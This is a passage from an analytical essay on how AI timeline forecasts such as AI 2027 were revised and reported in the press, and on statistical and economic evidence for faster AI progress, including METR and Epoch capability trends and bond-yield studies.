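Marcus, a critic who had always considered the scenario fiction rather than science, had noticed the revision sooner. In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote on X that things were going "somewhat slower" than the scenario. He added that the authors' timelines had been longer than 2027 when they published and were now "a bit longer still", at around 2030 with a lot of uncertainty. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Marcus told readers that they could rest more easily and that even Kokotajlo now doubted that AGI would arrive this decade.

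That was narrowly true, since the median was around 2030. But a median around 2030 does not support Marcus's much stronger statement that AGI is not coming in 2027, or at any time in President Trump's second term, because someone with that median can still give those earlier years a substantial probability.

Marcus also reported that the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan was angry at having been "sold a bill of goods". People in Washington had taken the scenario seriously, and Vice President JD Vance had read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). But Krishnan had already dismissed imminent AGI after GPT-5's release in August, so Kokotajlo's post angered him but did little to change his opinion.

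### Checking the authors' complaints

On 6 January 2026 the *Guardian* ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The new model forecast what AI would be able to do and gave no date for humanity's destruction. Other outlets ran their own stories, and on 27 January the authors published a list of errors in the coverage.

They complained first that the *Guardian*, *Inc.* and the *Daily Mirror* had implied they were confident about 2027. *Inc.*'s *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026) certainly did, as it opens by stating that Kokotajlo predicted the end of the world for April 2027. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives later in 2027, and humanity dies in only one of the two endings, around 2030. They rightly did not accuse the *Independent*, whose *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* correctly calls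 2027 the most likely year and quotes Kokotajlo's remark that the authors' timelines were already longer than that.

The second complaint was that the *Guardian*, the *Independent*, the *Washington Post* and the *Daily Mirror* had compared the old model's mode with a different statistic from the new model. The *Independent* contrasts 2027 with automated coding in the 2030s and superintelligence in 2034, a few paragraphs after quoting the remark that should have prevented this comparison. It also describes the delay as "about three years", which is close to the difference between the two models but hard to reconcile with a move from 2027 to 2034.

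The new statistic came from running the model once with every input set to its median value, so it was not a median either. Such a run can give a very different date from the median of many runs. Suppose AI requires two advances, each equally likely to take 1, 2 or 9 years, and companies work on both at once. With each input at its median of 2 years, a single run gives 2 years. But the chance that both advances take 2 years or less is 2/3 × 2/3, or 44%, so the median is 9 years.

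The third complaint was that the same four newspapers presented the results on the model's website, which were based on Lifland's inputs, as Kokotajlo's view. This complaint is the weakest of the three against the *Independent*, which attributes 2034 to the group's model and separately gives Kokotajlo's own estimate as "around 2030". The 2034 date was not Lifland's considered opinion either, since Lifland expected automated coding about 18 months later than the model predicted, and AGI about 18 months earlier.

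*Inc.* made both errors, though the authors left it out of the second and third complaints. It compared 2027 with 2034 and stated that Kokotajlo "forecasts" superintelligence in 2034. The authors also missed a mistake in the *Independent*, which presents Kokotajlo's post on X as an explanation of the December model, although he wrote the post in November.

The *Independent*'s headline also quoted a warning that AI could be the last technology humanity ever builds. The warning came from Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher who was not involved in the scenario and disagreed with its timeline. Barez made the warning conditional on nobody working out how to make AI safe, but the headline omitted that condition and put the quotation next to the words "doom timeline".

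The project emailed the publications. Only one replied, and it denied that anything was wrong.

### Did the title invite the mistake?

The authors are partly to blame. They put a year in the title, wrote a dated story around it and called it their best guess, so readers could easily think the authors expected the event by 2027. The authors concede that they did not prominently report their old medians or their new mode. On 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication, they added a note explaining that 2027 was the mode.

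The misreading also began long before January. *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025) ran in the *New York Times* in May 2025 under the headline "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination", although Kokotajlo said in the interview that 2028 was a better estimate. The announcement's subtitle had made the same qualification, but a blog subtitle reaches fewer readers than a title.

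A title like *AI, 2027 or Later* would have been more accurate, though probably fewer people would have read it. The authors still use years in their titles. *AI 2040*, released in July 2026, is named for the year until which they want governments and companies to delay superintelligence, not for the mode or median of a forecast.

### Back towards 2027

The forecasts soon began to move back toward earlier dates. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published on 2 April 2026, moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, shortened the timelines only slightly, but the group felt more confident because it had two more ways to estimate the date, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue.

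In November, METR's estimate that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic changed the forecasts much more. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. This is roughly an AI so good at research that a company would rather use it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest of the group, had previously given it an even chance of arriving before 2029. Zvi reports in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that Lifland's median moved from about 2030 to 2027, and that Kokotajlo had given progress this fast only about a 4% chance.

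The November post is subtitled "Our timelines have shortened", and according to its title, the intelligence explosion, a rapid acceleration as AI improves AI, will happen in 2027 "after all". The authors had become more confident in 2027 than they were in April 2025, when it was the most likely single year but Kokotajlo's median was already 2028, so "after all" wrongly makes it sound as if they had returned to their original forecast. They gave probabilities of 35% to 65% that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028, so some of them still thought it more likely to come later.

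Sympathetic commentators can leave out this uncertainty too. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, introduces an interview by saying that Kokotajlo "expects superintelligence next year". The same introduction says Kokotajlo puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50%, which leaves a substantial chance that it comes in 2028 or later. The other guest, Ege Erdil, put the chance of one before 2029 at around 20%.

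Zvi thought a superhuman researcher in 2027 was somewhat less likely than not, and worried that people were starting to treat superintelligence that year as the baseline. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cited data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handled much shorter tasks in messy real work than the forecasts implied, and that the gap was growing.

### Which revisions made the news

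By 7 January, the later date had appeared in Qubit's *Nem fejlődik elég gyorsan az AI, halasztani kell a világvégét* (2026) in Hungary, on TechCentral.ie in Ireland and in eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) in the United States. The eWeek article also pointed out that 2027 had never been a certainty. In Croatia, Bug.hr's headline, *Predviđao je da će AI uništiti čovječanstvo do 2027*, claimed that Kokotajlo had predicted humanity's destruction by 2027. Qubit put the predicted destruction a few years after 2027, and TechCentral.ie put it by the mid-2030s.

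Qubit, Bug.hr and TechCentral.ie seem to have retold the same original article, so they probably did not decide independently that the story mattered. Qubit and Bug.hr both quote Henry Papadatos, the head of the nonprofit SaferAI, and all three describe AI clearing people away to make room for solar panels and data centres.

The April revision, which moved the dates earlier, received much less attention. The only known report, *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026), appeared on a minor website. It correctly compared the old medians with the new ones, which several national newspapers had failed to do in January.

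November's move to earlier dates also reached general readers, which suggests that the press doesn't simply prefer news that AI is slowing down. Omni's *Ny AI-rapport väcker skräck* drew on a Swedish news service, which quoted Lifland's fear that humanity might lose control of its future within three to twelve months. Mother Jones quoted Kokotajlo as "scared, sad, and angry", but also explained that most people in AI safety still thought such extreme risks were more likely years away than months.

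Nobody has systematically counted the reports of each revision, and a handful of articles can't establish a pattern. The difference in coverage between January and April also has ordinary explanations. A forecaster who postpones a predicted catastrophe makes a better story than a quarterly update about software engineers, and the dates in April moved by only about 18 months. In November there was a large revision, a new report from METR and several frightened experts. Newspapers that favour surprising events, as in Nimark's model, would have covered the three revisions much as they were actually covered.

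## Detecting a change in the pace of AI capabilities

*AI 2027* revised its dates twice in a year, partly because its estimate of the pace of AI progress changed. That pace is hard to see in the news, because an article about a new model gives its scores and perhaps those of its predecessor. Detecting a change of pace takes a series of scores for models tested in the same way over years. METR and the research organisation Epoch AI maintain the two best-known series.

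### Putting very different models on one scale

Ordinary benchmarks can't supply a long series, because they saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. METR gets around this by measuring the difficulty of tasks in human time. As Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains, METR combined three sets of tasks. The easiest are 66 single steps that take a software developer between 1 and 30 seconds, and the hardest are research problems on which most experts make progress if they have eight hours. For each model, METR then fits a curve of the form

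chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the time a skilled person needs and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h the chance is 50%, so h is the model's time horizon.

METR's method needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it completes, and METR is running out of tasks that new models fail. Its estimates have therefore become less precise, at a time when forecasters especially want to know whether progress is speeding up. METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at 4.8 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.8 to 20 hours. For the next version, Opus 4.6, the interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, according to Understanding AI, which quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." By April 2026 the best horizon was about 17 hours, but METR considers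 estimates above 16 hours unreliable, as the website Globaia notes.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from more than 50 benchmarks. Its statistical model assumes that a model with capability C, tested on a benchmark with difficulty D, will score

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where α describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch AI estimates all these numbers together from whatever results exist. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and an α of 0.2. Models with capabilities of 130 and 150 would score 12% and 88% on it, but models at 160 and 170 would score 98% and nearly 100%, which hardly separates them. On a harder benchmark, with a difficulty of 165, those last two would score 27% and 73%. Models with results on both benchmarks link the two, so the index can compare the weakest model with the strongest even if no single test suits both.

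The units of Epoch AI's index are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and scores other models relative to those two. A forum post, *General capability*, compares the index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. This makes an acceleration harder to detect, because stretching the upper part of a scale makes steady progress look as if it is speeding up. Old scores also shift when Epoch AI refits the index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was two points ahead of GPT-5.2 in the data to December 2025, but slightly behind it in the data of September 2026.

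### One line or two

Analysts plot time horizons on a logarithmic scale, which turns steady exponential growth into a straight line, and look for a bend. Epoch AI's index needs no logarithm, since steady progress is already roughly straight on it. The analyst first fits a single line, y = a + bt, and then a line with a bend in it:

y = a + bt + c × max(0, t − τ),

where τ is the date of the bend and c is the change in slope after it. The bent line will always fit at least as well, because it has two more adjustable numbers. What matters is whether it fits *enough* better.

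Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* applies this method to 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, of which 17 set a new record when they came out. The best fit among 5,000 possible dates for the bend was 8 April 2024. The top score rose by 8.3 points per year before that date and 15.5 points per year afterwards, or 1.85 times as fast.

To compare the two fits, Epoch AI used the Akaike information criterion,

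AIC = n ln(RSS/n) + 2k,

where RSS is the sum of the squared errors, n is the number of points and k is the number of adjustable numbers. Lower is better. The straight line scored 48.8 and the bent one 43.6. Those scores imply that the bend removed about 42% of the squared error. That is worth 9.2 points, and the penalty for two extra numbers takes back 4. The remaining 5.2 points give an evidence ratio of e^(5.2/2), or 13.5, in favour of the bend. A stricter criterion, which penalises extra numbers more heavily, gives 5.7.

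The penalty treats the date of the bend like any other fitted number, which is lenient towards an analyst who has tried 5,000 dates and kept the best. The usual remedy is to generate many artificial series from a single straight line, run the same search on each, and count how often the best bend improves the fit as much as the real one did. A standard approximation gives a rough estimate. If the 17 records were evenly spaced with independent errors, an improvement this large would occur by chance about 0.7% of the time for a date chosen in advance, and about 4% of the time after a search like Epoch AI's. There is still evidence of a bend, but it is weaker than the ratio of 13.5 suggests.

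Epoch AI also resampled its data 2,000 times, and the bent line scored better than the straight one in 80% to 90% of the samples, depending on the criterion. This shows that the result doesn't depend on one or two models, but because every sample came from the real data, it doesn't measure how often the search would find a bend in a trend that was actually straight. The date of the bend remained very uncertain, with a 90% interval from March 2023 to August 2024, and the estimated speed-up ranged from 1.3 to 3.1 times.

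Epoch AI also did not compare the bent line with a smooth curve, though it acknowledges in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that real accelerations may be more continuous. If an acceleration were smooth, a bent line would still fit it better than a straight one, and the bend would fall on a date when nothing in particular happened. People in the lake-freeze experiment similarly saw a break in gradual warming.

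### Why the first months say little

Suppose that time horizons have been doubling every 210 days and then start doubling every 135 days. A model on the new trend t days after the change will have a time horizon 2^(t/135 − t/210) times as long as one on the old trend. Suppose also that individual models typically land a factor of 1.5 above or below their trend. The last column of the table divides the logarithm of the gap between the trends by the logarithm of this scatter.

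| Time since the change | Growth at the old pace | Growth at the new pace | Gap between the trends | Gap relative to scatter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.35× | 1.6× | 1.2× | 0.4 |
| 6 months | 1.8× | 2.6× | 1.4× | 0.8 |
| 1 year | 3.3× | 6.5× | 1.95× | 1.7 |
| 2 years | 11× | 42× | 3.8× | 3.3 |

Three months after the pace of AI progress increases, a model exactly on the new trend has a likelihood ratio of only 1.09 in favour of the faster pace. After a year, the ratio for one such model is 3.9. If a model arrives every two months and each is exactly on the new trend, their combined ratio is 1.7 after six months and 32 after a year. These ratios are optimistic because they assume the forecaster already knows both possible speeds and the date of the change.

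A news report on one release usually compares it with the previous one instead of pooling data from many releases. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 had a time horizon of 137 minutes in August 2025. On 19 November OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a horizon of 162 minutes, which implies a doubling time of 440 days measured from GPT-5. Five days later Anthropic released Opus 4.5, with a horizon of 289 minutes, which implies a doubling time of 102 days from the same starting point. A reporter could have announced a sharp slowdown from the first model and a dramatic acceleration from the second, although the confidence intervals for their horizons overlapped widely.

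### The speed-up after 2024

METR first published its time-horizon trend in March 2025, with a doubling time of seven months. It noted that the pace might have risen in 2024, but the blog post *METR Time Horizons* reports that only six models supported this. In August 2025 Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, put the doubling time at 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days so far in 2025. Greenblatt warned that a one-time jump when OpenAI released o3 that April could account for the faster pace. The data were consistent with this explanation, since the horizon doubled every 98 days between o1 and o3 and every 192 days between o3 and GPT-5.

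In the summer of 2025, a careful person could believe either that AI progress had accelerated lastingly or that it had made a jump that would fade. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) recalls making forecasts about halfway between the slower and faster trends because it was unclear whether the faster one would continue, as it later did.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) used a better test. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each series, checked how well each curve predicted the capabilities of models released in the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated. A curve that fits noise will usually predict badly, so this gives some protection against finding a break merely by looking for one. Epoch AI also filled in the days between releases, because more frequent releases can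 look like faster progress.

Three of the four measures had sped up: the capabilities index, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests. Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, described them best. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. A single straight line predicted best on the fourth measure, which is based on a coding test called WeirdML. WeirdML allows a model five attempts to submit working code, with no outside tools, and companies may not have trained their models for that. But the WeirdML data cover only about a year before reasoning models, so a change in pace could easily have gone undetected.

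The measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning. Epoch AI cautions that progress in other abilities may not have sped up as much.

Later models are a better test of the bend, because nobody had seen their scores when it was found. Using data to September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the record had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for other models, and it published a 90% range for future records. OpenAI's and Anthropic's strongest July releases were within that range, so the lack of a new record between June and 1 September did not by itself indicate a stall. In November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, according to Globaia. The trend predicted about 168, so the model was about five months ahead of the trend and close to the upper end of the range. This could be the start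 of another bend, or just one unusually good model.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The newest claim of an acceleration is based mostly on models the public can't use. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, four METR researchers studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The company gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute, internal surveys and about 15 interviews with key staff. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes their report at length.

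METR's central measurement came from another pair of lines, fitted to Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 afterwards, or 1.9 times the earlier pace (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Based on everything it saw, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on *well-specified* tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

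An increase from 15 to 29 points a year on Epoch AI's index adds only 3.5 points in three months, which is about the uncertainty in a single frontier model's score. Over a year, it adds 14 points. A doubling of the pace is therefore large enough to detect in twelve months of data, but a 20% speed-up could still be missed.

The unreleased models made a big difference. Three of them finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. thezvi concedes that someone looking only at public models could argue for a single jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. Anthropic's earlier estimate, which left out the newest models, was 1.7.

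METR is less sure why the pace rose. It is confident that training compute did not start growing faster. It guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other causes probably mattered a great deal in late 2025. In informal polls, staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR called those answers very weak evidence because people put little effort into them and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount. In May, METR (2026) had also criticised an Anthropic risk report for relying on a small staff survey with poorly framed questions.

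### Objections to the estimate

Anthropic had the right to redact anything in the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them might give other developers a roadmap for going faster. The second reason is plausible if the conclusion is right, but without the evidence, outsiders can't tell whether it is. METR says the public has to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal.

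The redactions matter most for the forecast covering the next 12 months. METR saw no shortage of ideas, compute or data that would stop progress in that period, but its view of these bottlenecks changed several times during the project. Readers can't follow METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted its analysis of the bottlenecks.

Mother Jones also reports doubts about METR's independence, since its access depends on the company's goodwill. One co-author received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and turned it down. But METR takes no money from AI companies. According to thezvi, its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so the result is somewhat less likely to be wishful thinking.

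The estimated speed-up also depends on which models are included. It fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR added other companies' models to Anthropic's. If Anthropic was behind its rivals in 2025, some of its later progress was catching up, and 1.4 is the better estimate for the field as a whole. But 1.4 is too low if the rivals' earlier models were tuned more closely to these benchmarks.

Combining data from several companies can also make growth appear to accelerate when no individual company has sped up. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, gives an example using revenue. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, although OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. Combined growth sped up largely because Anthropic, the faster-growing company, came to make up a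 larger share of the total. Similarly, a record score can start rising faster when a fast-improving company overtakes a slower one.

AI may improve faster on tests than at real work. METR acknowledges that its index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. Naam points out that between June and October 2026, the length of task that AI could handle at 80% reliability in OpenAI's own research grew far more slowly than either the *AI 2027* scenario or extrapolations of METR's trend implied.

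### Google DeepMind and OpenAI found less

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The company's internal capability index had risen steadily, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

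Google's leaders sounded more excited that month. *2027*, by therandomarchivist, quotes the co-founder Sergey Brin as saying on 14 October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill". RSI is *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI helps to build better AI. Two weeks later the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI was already speeding up training and releases. These statements don't strictly conflict with an unchanged overall pace, because AI can save researchers time while each further improvement gets harder to find. But a company's measurements deserve more weight than its earnings call when the two suggest different conclusions.

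OpenAI's figures, published in mid-November, also showed only a small increase in the company's rate of progress on a measure similar to METR's, according to Mother Jones. The magazine adds that OpenAI's data were richer than those in the METR report.

Anthropic may have gained more from AI than its rivals. The companies' indexes may also contain different tests or cover different numbers of unreleased models. Another possibility is that Anthropic's earlier pace was unusually slow, which would make an ordinary year look like a doubling. METR raises a version of this possibility. One company reported a doubling and two reported little change, so the evidence for a faster pace is much weaker for the whole industry than for Anthropic.

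### A report published in election week

METR's report came out on 5 November, two days after the US midterm elections, in what Mother Jones calls a "midterms-dominated news cycle". The Associated Press (AP) still sent out a story on it, which ETV Bharat carried in India the next day, and Infobae covered the findings in Spanish.

Both stories stressed the company's conduct. AP's first sentence contrasted the doubled speed with the chief executive's calls for the industry to slow down, and Infobae reported in its headline that Anthropic had not put the brakes on. That contrast was real and newsworthy, but it makes the finding sound firmer than it is. AP's opening left out both the restriction to well-specified tasks and the range from 1.3 to 3. Despite its dramatic headline, Infobae gave both in its third paragraph and then explained the redactions.

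No known study has measured how much attention the election drew away from the report, but the loss probably made little difference to specialists. The AI Futures Project published its revised forecasts on 10 November, five days after the report appeared, and ran METR's figures through its own model. Any effect of the timing would have been on people who depend on general news, and no known poll asked them about AI timelines just before and just after the report.

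### Jump, faster line or feedback loop

According to Globaia, three researchers at the organisation Scheme argue that METR's data fit a one-time jump as well as they fit a feedback loop in which each gain speeds up the next. These two possibilities, and a third in which the new pace holds, lead to different scores on Anthropic's index.

| What happened after October 2025 | Gain from October 2026 to April 2027 | Gain from October 2026 to October 2027 |
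|---|---|---|
| A one-time jump, then the old pace | About 7 points | About 15 points |
| A lasting move to the new pace | About 14 points | About 29 points |
| A feedback loop | More than 14 points | Well over 29 points |

If Anthropic publishes the scores, the first two rows should be distinguishable by spring 2027, because a gap of seven points is about twice the uncertainty in one model's score. It would take longer to distinguish a loop from a steady fast pace. A deliberate slowdown of the kind Amodei has called for would make the scores harder to interpret, since it would lower them even if AI were helping as much as before.

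Scores on the same index can't show whether the acceleration extends beyond what the index measures. If it does, progress should also speed up on tests that companies have not trained for, such as WeirdML, and on the messy internal work that OpenAI has begun to track. A faster pace at Google DeepMind and OpenAI would count against the idea that Anthropic was only catching up.

Identifying the cause of a jump in capabilities requires different evidence from detecting it. The Scheme researchers suggest that one unusually large training run might explain the jump, and that the underlying speed-up would then be only 1.2 to 1.5 times. If so, later models trained with similar amounts of compute would show little further gain. A company could measure AI's own contribution by randomly assigning comparable research projects to teams with and without its newest model, then counting how many each team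 finished. This would take some research time, but it would replace staff members' guesses about their own productivity with a measurement.

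## Detecting transformation in economic data

A company's AI models can improve twice as fast as before without visibly affecting the economy. If AI becomes transformative, the change should eventually be obvious in national statistics, but forecasters want to recognise it early, and some data should change sooner than others. Long-term interest rates depend partly on what investors expect, so they could rise years before the economy changes. Investment in computers and software would grow while companies adopted AI. Output growth would probably speed up last.

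### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus proposed tests of whether the US economy was nearing a "singularity", when computing would push growth above 20% a year.

Cheaper computing doesn't guarantee faster growth, because people also need food, housing and other things that software can't replace. Suppose productivity grows by 10% a year in information and by 1% in everything else, and information makes up a share *s* of spending. The economy then grows by about

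s × 10% + (1 − s) × 1%.

If information makes up 20% of spending, growth is 2.8%. If buyers switch to information as it gets cheaper and its share reaches 80%, growth rises to 8.2%. If they have little use for more of it, they spend less on it as its price falls, and a share of 2% would leave growth at 1.2% even if computers keep improving quickly. The same reasoning applies to companies choosing between computers and workers, so Nordhaus looked for rising shares as well as faster growth.

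| What should happen near a singularity | What Nordhaus found in US data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spending shifts to industries with fast productivity growth | No such shift | Negative |
| Productivity growth speeds up | 1.3% a year on average from 1949 to 2014, declining slightly | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rises | Up by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
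| Capital goods get cheaper, relative to wages, at a faster rate | Price fell by 1.5% a year in the 1990s and 0.5% a year in 2000–2012 | Negative |
| Capital grows much faster than output | Capital grew slightly more slowly than output | Negative |
| Information technology's share of capital rises | Software rose from 0.7% of capital in 1990 to 1.6% in 2012 | Positive |
| Wages rise faster | Growth fell from 2.0% a year in the 1990s to 1.1% in 2000–2013 | Negative |

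In Nordhaus's model, growth passes 20% when capital receives about 80% of income. If capital's share kept rising at the pace measured since 2000, it would reach that level around 2100. Nordhaus calls this kind of projection primitive. It also follows a straight line, so it leaves out the acceleration that the tests are meant to detect.

The two positive results come from the most reliable tests. Statisticians can easily underestimate productivity when products improve or are free, as with many phone apps, but shares of income and capital depend much less on how statisticians value these products.

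### A monthly scoreboard

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* keeps three of Nordhaus's tests and adds other measures, such as electricity generation, for a total of 12 indicators. It omits the ratio of capital to output, partly because very productive machines could lower the ratio instead of raising it. Nordhaus's negative result on that test may therefore be only weak evidence against an approaching singularity.

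In July 2026 the lab saw no decisive evidence of transformation overall. It rated two indicators as "strong" evidence, four as "mild" and six as "neutral". The strong ones were capital's share of income and the share of software and research in companies' fixed assets. Output growth and both measures of productivity growth were neutral.

The label "strong" overstates the evidence from these two indicators. The lab simulates how each indicator might have behaved after 2019 if its earlier trend had stopped in 2010, then checks whether the real figure is in the top 5% of the simulations. An indicator can pass this test by continuing an old upward trend, and the lab says both strong indicators did. Their rise could be an early sign of transformation, but it is not a structural change. A "mild" rating requires only the top 20%, so chance alone would put two or three of 12 indicators in the mild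 or strong categories.

The categories can also make a small change look like news when it crosses a threshold. For example, the lab moved real interest rates from "neutral" in its June version to "mild" in July, but described them in the same words both times.

### Why people who expect transformation should save less

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that interest rates could reveal investors' expectations of transformative AI. People who expect to be far richer soon have little reason to save, and neither do people who expect to be dead. When people save less, borrowers have to offer a higher *real* interest rate, which is the rate after inflation. The simplest version is

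r = ρ + g/σ,

where r is the real interest rate and g is the growth of consumption. People discount the future at the rate ρ, partly because they may not live to see it, and σ measures how readily they shift spending from one year to another. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 1% gives a real rate of 2%. Growth of 30%, Chow and colleagues' benchmark for transformative AI, would give 31%.

Share prices are a poorer guide, because extinction would make shares worthless while rapid growth might raise their value. This is another reason to infer little about timelines from the January 2025 sell-off.

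The 31% figure assumes that investors are certain. A smaller chance of transformation has a much smaller effect, especially on long bonds. Suppose real yields would be 2% without AI, and investors see a 20% chance that AI will make a bond's payout worthless before it arrives, either by killing everyone or by making them so rich that they don't need the money. That lowers the bond's price by 20%, which raises its yield as follows.

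| Chance that the payout is worthless when it arrives | 10-year real yield | 30-year real yield |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 3.1% | 2.4% |
| 20% | 4.3% | 2.8% |
| 50% | 9.3% | 4.4% |

On 23 November 2026, real yields on US bonds were 2.78% for ten years and 3.19% for 30, according to *US-Anleihen* (2026) on the German finance site aktiencheck.de. The ten-year yield had risen by about one percentage point in a year. If expectations of transformative AI had caused the whole rise, investors would have raised their estimate of its chance within ten years by roughly 9 percentage points. Yields this low are hard to reconcile with a widespread belief that transformation is likely within a decade, but they are consistent with investors seeing a modest chance of it.

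In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin said that real interest rates in March were the highest in more than 20 years but within historical norms, and far below what 30% growth would require. He added that it would be hard to tell from interest rates whether investors expected growth of 5%.

Investors may also be wrong. When Chow and colleagues first published the argument in an online forum, they offered two explanations for low interest rates: transformative AI is far away, or markets are radically underestimating it.

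The theory has exceptions too. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that people save more when growth becomes more uncertain, which lowers rates. Extra money could also remain valuable to people who are already rich if AI brings new products, such as a treatment that doesn't exist yet. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) likewise objects that economic growth "is not really one thing".

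High interest rates also have ordinary causes. Mint's *Inflation isn’t causing the bond selloff. Blame this instead* points to government debt of $40 trillion and heavy borrowing by companies, including for AI. Borrowing for AI links AI to high rates, but it shows that companies are building data centres, which they might do even if investors in general expected no transformation.

### Bond yields around 30 model releases

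One way to separate AI from other causes is to measure how yields move when investors learn something about AI. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) does this using the release dates of major models. Its July 2026 revision covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025, for models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Long-term yields fell around the releases, on average by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

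To see whether chance could explain this, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the analysis 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. After adjusting for testing many kinds of bond, they found that a result this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time when they counted 15 trading days on each side of a release, and 13% of the time with 30. A test with different assumptions gave 8% and 15%. The fall is probably real, but the evidence is not overwhelming.

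Andrews and Farboodi divided the releases by whether the median Metaculus date for general AI moved earlier or later around each one. Yields fell significantly around the 17 releases where the date moved earlier, but not around the other 13. The split is rough because a median date can move later simply as time passes.

The fall began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, so news coverage of the launches cannot have started it. Outside testers sometimes had early access, so information may have leaked. The result for long-term bonds also held when Andrews and Farboodi controlled for a daily index of the tone of economic news.

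The direction of the change is puzzling. In the simplest model, falling yields mean that investors expect less growth, or think extinction and unlimited abundance are less likely. The average release would correspond to a drop of 0.049 percentage points in expected annual consumption growth. Thirty such drops would total about 1.5 points, a large part of normal growth. That seems an odd response to evidence that AI is improving faster.

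Other explanations are consistent with investors being optimistic about AI. The profits from AI may go mainly to shareholders, so the people who buy safe bonds expect to be poorer. Wealthy shareholders may also put much of their gains into bonds. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* favours a third explanation, that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its debt more valuable.

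Two of Andrews and Farboodi's other results count somewhat against that last explanation. If only government debt had become safer, the gap between corporate and government yields should have widened when the Metaculus date moved earlier, but it narrowed slightly. The cost of insuring against a US default also showed no strong pattern. Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields *rose* around the release of models that anyone could download, which makes the yield movements even harder to interpret.

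Coverage of this study could easily have misled readers. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) reprinted the abstract of an earlier version and answered the title's question with "No". The 2026 abstract concludes that investors may take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, although yields fell in both versions. MIT Sloan wrongly told readers that bond prices had fallen, when prices rise as yields fall.

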